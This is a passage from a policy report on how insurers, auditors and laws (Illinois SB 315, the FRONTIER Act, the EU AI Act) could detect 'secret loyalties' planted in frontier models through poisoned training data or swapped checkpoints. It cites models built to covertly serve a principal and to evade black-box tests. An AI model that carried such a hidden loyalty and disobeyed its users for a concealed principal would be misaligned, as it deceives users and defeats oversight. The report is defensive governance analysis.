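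Established insurers are also preparing to withdraw some of the silent cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and claims such as defamation from a general liability policy, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions across 49 states, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports. Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. AIG, for example, told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to use any. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, says it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes one.

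Insurers particularly worry about receiving many claims at once. aicentral reports in *The coverage gap* that an executive at Aon, another broker, said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. A fault in one widely used model, though, could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day. A hidden loyalty in such a model would have the same effect, since every customer would be using the same weights.

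Some of the new policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. This wording could help an auditor of training. If the schedule identified the model by its hash, a developer that secretly swapped in another version would risk losing its cover.

### Reading AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance startup co-founded by a former Anthropic employee, has written a standard for insurers and customers to rely on. AIUC positions the standard, launched in 2025, as a "SOC 2 for AI agents", according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard has more than 50 controls, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

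AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, describes the procedure. An accredited outside auditor, such as BSI, checks the company's controls. AIUC then tests the agent itself and decides whether to issue a certificate. For example, if the danger is that a customer-service agent will pay refunds it should not, the auditor examines the agent's permitted tools, transaction limits and logs, and a tester tries to make the agent exceed its limits.

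The AIUC-1 standard addresses training under data and privacy. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a control that requires a company to have a policy on how it uses customers' data to train models, and the Cloud Security Alliance mentions safeguards against unauthorised training. These measures protect customers from having their data used without permission, but do not protect the model from poisoned data.

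The control on approving changes, E004.1, could come closer to checking training-process integrity. If a company counts fine-tuning as a change, an auditor could ask who approved it. AIUC also advised the Financial Stability Board that banks should reassess an AI system when its fine-tuning changes. But AIUC-1 certifies a particular agent, and the company that runs the agent has often bought the underlying model from another developer. The company can show who approved its own changes, but it usually has no access to the developer's reward code or checkpoints.

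AIUC argues that an assessment of the underlying model can't establish whether a bank has set up its agent properly. Testing the agent also can't establish whether the model was trained properly. A refund agent could pass every test of its tools and limits while running on a model with a secret loyalty. An insurer worried about this would need a second certificate, from the developer, covering how it trained the model.

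### Would an insurer look for a secret loyalty?

Trout, who works at AIUC, lists the usual tests of whether a risk is insurable: there are many similar, independent cases; a loss is accidental and has a definite time, place and cause; its probability can be calculated; and the premium is affordable. Secret loyalties do badly on nearly all of these tests.

No insurer has a record of past losses from secret loyalties. That need not rule out cover, since insurers already price some rare disasters by modeling their causes. In Trout's case studies, insurers priced risks fairly well once they knew to think about them, and suffered their worst losses from risks they hadn't considered. Insurers can now consider secret loyalties, but they still need numbers to price them, and red-team exercises could provide some.

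Delayed harm makes this insurance harder to price. Someone might plant a hidden loyalty in a model in 2027 that does no visible harm until 2032. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims made while it is in force, so the 2027 insurer would owe nothing. Under an "occurrence" policy, that insurer might have to pay years later, as insurers did for asbestos, when it would be too late to change anybody's behaviour by raising the premium. However, an insurer that sells a claims-made policy in 2032 has good reason to ask for the 2027 training records.

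The possible losses are also too large for insurers to cover. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A limit on what an insurer pays also limits what it will spend on inspection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loyalty has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, and that an audit would halve that chance. The audit is worth $250 million a year to the public. An insurer whose policy pays at most $2 billion would gain only $1 million a year from it, barely the price of an AAL-2 audit. If the policy paid up to $20 billion, the insurer would gain $10 million a year, enough to pay for an AAL-3 audit.

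Even these figures depend on the victims being able to claim. A company that lost sales because a model quietly recommended its competitor might never find out. Trout accepts that liability law works poorly when harm is spread thinly or has no clear chain of causes. If the loyalty helped someone seize power, the victims might have no independent court left in which to sue.

The hardest problem is that the insurer's own customer may have planted the loyalty. Insurers usually exclude deliberate acts by the people they insure, so whether a policy pays depends on who planted it. The table shows whether an ordinary liability policy would likely pay in each case, although the wording of policies varies.

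| Who planted the loyalty | Would the policy pay? | Insurer's reason to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer acting against the company | Quite possibly, because the company did not intend it | Strong |
| A foreign intelligence service | Doubtful, if the insurer can call the attack a warlike act | Weak if the exclusion holds |
| The chief executive | Probably not, because a court may treat the executive's intention as the company's | Weak, and proof of guilt could save the insurer money |

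The insurer therefore has the strongest reason to look for a lone engineer and much less reason to look for a disloyal chief executive. Requiring a second person's approval already works best against the engineer, while the chief executive can get around it.

The gap may be smaller in practice than it appears in the table. An insurer doesn't know in advance who will tamper with a model, and it may not be able to prove afterwards that an executive gave the order, so it may want controls that work against everybody, such as approvers chosen by lot. Cyber insurers already require customers to use extra login checks, and an insurer could just as easily require two approvals for every training run.

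Directors' and officers' insurance also covers executives personally. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances deny this cover because of a safety issue that staff had reported internally under the White House Accord. That risk might lead an honest executive to act on a report, but it might also lead executives to discourage staff from writing reports, which would leave the auditor with less evidence.

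### Compulsory cover and a public backstop

Developers are unlikely to buy the necessary cover voluntarily, and insurers are unlikely to sell it. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and none to offer cover far above $500 million. He expects the premium to be 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, whereas cyber cover typically costs 0.5% or less.

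His solution is to require the few developers at the frontier to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude the threats they normally exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure. Developers also could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would do little to restrain the parent. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million, or about 1.6% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout had already proposed making developers strictly liable for such events, up to a limit, with nobody else liable. (Relief from liability for audited developers, as California's SB 813 proposed, would work against this by reducing what the insurer stands to lose.)

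No single insurer would offer this much cover, so Trout wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. If they refused, the government would force insurers into a pool like ANI. He prefers the mutual because its premiums would be lower and developers could lend it their engineers. A mutual makes sense for most accidents, since each member would lose money through another's carelessness, but the pool seems better for secret loyalties because it would not belong to the executives its inspectors might need to investigate.

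Either body would still need a rule about deliberate acts. The law could make the insurer pay the victims even if a chief executive planted the loyalty, then let it recover the money from the executive and the company. The insurer would rarely recover much after a catastrophe, so it would have a strong reason to look for override beforehand. The law would also have to define the event that triggers payment. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", and for a planted loyalty there are at least three candidates: the training run, the model's release and the first harmful act.

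A government backstop could cover losses above the private limit, and some people in the industry have asked for one. A badly designed backstop would weaken the reason to inspect. The American oil industry, for example, pays a fixed tax per barrel into a fund for spills, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate. Trout suggests charging developers according to their risk instead, though the government would find that risk as hard to measure as a private insurer does. Brundage and colleagues want governments to take the smaller step of requiring explicit AI cover when they buy from frontier developers, and to rule quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions.

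Pooled inspection could begin before anyone offers billions of dollars of cover. Several insurers, each with a small policy, could split the cost of an AAL-2 audit by hiring one team of inspectors and sharing its findings. The team would also build the record of failed controls and successful red-team attacks that insurers need to set prices. But every insurer would depend on the same inspectors, so if the team missed a loyalty, all of them would miss it. AIUC warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence".

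## What the law requires

Insurers can refuse to cover a developer that keeps its training records closed, but only a law can force the developer to open them. By late 2026, Illinois had made yearly outside audits compulsory for the largest frontier developers, and a bill in Congress proposed the same nationally. No measure in the table, including these two, requires an outsider to attest that a developer trained a model by its declared process. The compulsory audits check whether a developer follows its "frontier AI framework", a public document on how it manages catastrophic risks, which can say very little about training.

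| Instrument | Who it covers | What an outsider checks | From when | Maximum penalty | Does the check reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year | A private auditor checks compliance with the framework and disclosure rules every year | 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Only where the framework covers it |
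| California SB 53 | Much the same developers | No yearly audit | 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors of AI systems | Whatever the client commissions | Compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | Only if the client wants it to |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers | No yearly audit | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
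| FRONTIER Act (a bill), large developers | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | A private auditor checks compliance with the framework every year | One year after enactment | $1 million per violation per day | Only where the framework covers it |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill), very large developers | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | A licensed verifier also judges whether the framework and practices are adequate, at least every six months | One year after a verifier with spare capacity gets a licence | $1 million per violation per day | Possibly |
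| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Outside evaluators test models, and the Commission may examine a model and its source code | Commission powers from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only if the Commission chooses to look |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses safety controls | Signed 29 September 2026 | None | It mentions monitoring during training |

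### Illinois audits the published framework

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the earlier laws in California and New York. The details here come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, so the signed law may differ in places.

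A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessments, security and the internal use of its models. The developer must then follow the framework. Each year the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with this part of the Act, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls in detail.

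A developer could therefore bring its training under the audit voluntarily. If its framework said that two people approve every post-training dataset, the auditor would have to check whether they did. But nothing requires the developer to include that rule, and it has a good reason not to. A developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework, so a precise framework is riskier than a vague one.

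The auditor has fairly strong rights of access. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and may restrict notes and copies, as in the secure rooms that Charnock and colleagues describe. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the reform. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result.

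The report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets, so they might never read the pages that matter most for training integrity.

This is a poor arrangement if the chief executive is the suspect. The Act's whistleblower rules handle the same problem better because they have an exception that the audit rules lack. A large developer must let safety staff report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

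The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. A developer that skipped its first audit would save little money but might avoid an embarrassing finding. The Act also prohibits materially false statements about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Lying about an approval rule that doesn't exist would violate this prohibition, but the company would pay the fine rather than the executive who lied.

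### California regulates the auditors

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a yearly third-party audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois later copied the template both laws follow, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the audit as Illinois's own addition. It identifies the final, amended New York text as bill S.8828. Officials in California and New York would learn about tampering mainly from the developer's own incident reports or from an employee. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the main features of SB 53.

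In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who conducts a "covered" AI audit in the state to register. Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the client within the past 12 months. That last rule would stop a researcher from leaving a developer and auditing the same training team a month later.

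SB 813 adds a voluntary licence for "independent verification organisations", the kind of body that Fathom campaigns for. If somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit of the developer by one of these organisations is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is much weaker than immunity, so an insurer could still lose a lot of money by covering a careless developer.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The definition of a covered audit may also exclude audits of how models are trained. It applies to controls necessary for compliance with state law, and no California law requires controls on who may change a training dataset. An auditor who attested to a developer's training in a voluntary audit might therefore not need to register.

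Governor Newsom then issued Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September, which brought forward the deadlines for both laws. The Mondaq commentary gives two dates for opening the register of auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also set a deadline of 16 November 2026 for recommendations, drawn up with national experts, on whether licensed verifiers should work on site at frontier developers. The experts also had to consider whether verifiers should check developers' frameworks and risk assessments, whether frontier models need a government-verified "kill switch", and whether developers should report loss-of-control incidents. On-site verifiers could read training records, but the recommendations would not be binding until the legislature or an agency acted on them.

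### The FRONTIER Act would judge adequacy

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, comes closest to what Brundage and colleagues want, because outsiders would judge the quality of a developer's practices as well as its honesty about them. Every large developer would have a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that about five companies would count as very large.

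The verifier would assess the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to any risks it detected. It would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to disclose any material limit on that access. Its reports would go to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so a chief executive could not withhold an unfavorable one. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

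The bill would also have the Commerce Department revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix. But verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so a careless verifier would risk only its licence. Some protection is probably necessary, since few firms would accept unlimited liability for a catastrophe.

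The Illinois text and the FRONTIER Act both require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but they define the term differently. In the Illinois text, unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so a developer that discovered a lone engineer's backdoor in a checkpoint would have to report it even if no one had been harmed.

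Six representatives from both parties introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In mid-September its main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

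Assessments would not start soon even if the bill passed quickly. If it became law in December 2026, the yearly compliance audits would start in December 2027, about when they start in Illinois. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the department took the full 180 days, the first verifier might not start until mid-2028.

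The wider package could also weaken state law. Saxena describes a provision that would impose a three-year override of state laws on how developers build models, and the office of Lori Trahan, the bill's other lead sponsor, says the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. If Congress passed the override but not the FRONTIER Act, Illinois might lose its audit requirement before anyone had carried out an audit.

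### The Commission may look, but nobody has to

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including a description of the training process and the data, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, manage systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

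Article 92 gives the Commission the strongest power of inspection in any of these instruments. The Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents do not establish whether it has complied or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. An expert who reads the reward code might find a line that favours one company. But the Commission decides when to use this power, so a developer could train many models without anyone examining how it trained them.

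Regular outside checks come instead from the Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Charnock and colleagues note that an appendix requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations. The Code's security measures also address insider threats. But the outside evaluators test the model, and black-box tests did very badly on the loyal models that Lamerton and Roger built. The appendix does not require the evaluators to compare the training run with the developer's description of it.

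### A voluntary accord

Six executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They committed themselves to "robust internal processes and controls", in four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
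- An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An "independent external auditor" or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

It is promising that the outside auditor is supposed to assess whatever controls the company uses during training, but those controls monitor the model, with particular attention to hacking, biosecurity and chemical threats. A company could monitor a model's behaviour every day without recording who approved its training data. The stated aim is also that models behave as the company intends, and a model secretly loyal to the chief executive may meet that aim if the chief executive intended the loyalty.

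A commentary in National Law Review notes that the Accord does not require companies to publish the results and assigns no agency to supervise them. It suggests that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps." The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and a common format for declaring how they train models would be a good subject for those meetings. However, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such cooperation may raise antitrust concerns.

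The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could probably act against AI companies over some broken promises. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC has used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies. The FTC would have to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. A claim that controls are "robust" would be hard to disprove. It would be much easier to prove a case against a company that told customers an independent auditor had examined its training controls when none had. The main doubt is whether the FTC would bring such a case, given that the president has said AI companies should police themselves.

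The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of four officials who lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's account of 26 October, the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which means the report is due around 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The account mentions no rules or findings from the force.

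### Would a secret loyalty count as a catastrophic risk?

The frameworks in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act cover only catastrophic risks, so an auditor's power to look for a secret loyalty depends partly on how that term is defined. Both texts define it as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either help create weapons of mass destruction (or cyber weapons, in the federal bill), commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

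Many loyalties would fall outside this. A model that quietly recommended one company's products would cause damage through thousands of small decisions. Lamerton and Roger's models encouraged individual users to commit violence, and that violence could be terrible without reaching 50 victims in one incident.

Forethought's main scenario is harder to classify. If a chief executive directed a loyal model to carry out a cyberattack, a lawyer could argue that the executive provided human oversight. The clause on evading control fits better, because a model with a secret loyalty disobeys its users whenever their interests conflict with its principal's. Both texts also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A developer that had made its model loyal to a president would surely cite that exclusion, although planting the loyalty might itself be unlawful.

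### The nearest clause and the words it lacks

Among the laws already passed, a provision in the Illinois law comes closest to addressing training integrity. It requires developers to describe in their framework how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Internal parties include employees, so the provision covers an engineer who edits a checkpoint or swaps in a poisoned model. An auditor must check each year that developers follow what they wrote about this protection. The FRONTIER Act has a similar provision but doesn't mention internal parties.

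The provision protects the weights but not what shapes them, such as the training data. An engineer who adds loyalty examples to a dataset changes the weights through an ordinary training run, and the developer could argue that nobody modified them without authority. The gap is even bigger if a chief executive orders the change, because it may then have every approval it needs and not count as "unauthorized". The developer also has to describe its general security practices, but not the history of any particular model.

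The Illinois legislature could close most of these gaps with a short amendment:

- Extend the line from unreleased weights to "training data, training code, reward code and model weights", and from unauthorised changes to "secret or unauthorized" ones.
- Add an eleventh subject to the framework: "the process by which the developer trains each frontier model, including who may change the data, code, rewards and weights and who must approve each change, whether or not the change could create a catastrophic risk".
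- Add to the auditor's report "an opinion on whether the developer trained each frontier model that it released or used extensively internally by that process, and disclosed every material exception".
- Make the developer keep the training records behind that opinion for as long as it must keep the audit report, which is the time the model is in use plus five years.
- Send the unredacted opinion to the Attorney General and the board's independent directors when management receives it.

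The eleventh subject would turn part of the framework into a declared process. Only the third change creates an attestation, and without it the others would do little for training integrity.

The amendment would still let a developer declare a weak process and follow it, because no Illinois official sets a minimum standard for frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set one, so the same wording would be a stronger requirement in the federal bill. For example, the department could require a second approver for every post-training dataset, and a developer whose process lacked one would fail the audit.

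A compulsory opinion could also reassure people too much, so the law could require auditors to state plainly in each one that it does not certify the model to be free of hidden behaviour.

A model released in early 2028 may begin pretraining in 2027, before the first compulsory audit. If the duty to keep training records started on the same day as the audits, the first auditors would find that much of the evidence was never recorded. The legislature could require record-keeping a year before the audits and limit the first audit opinions to post-training, where auditors can check approvals and hashes with ordinary methods.
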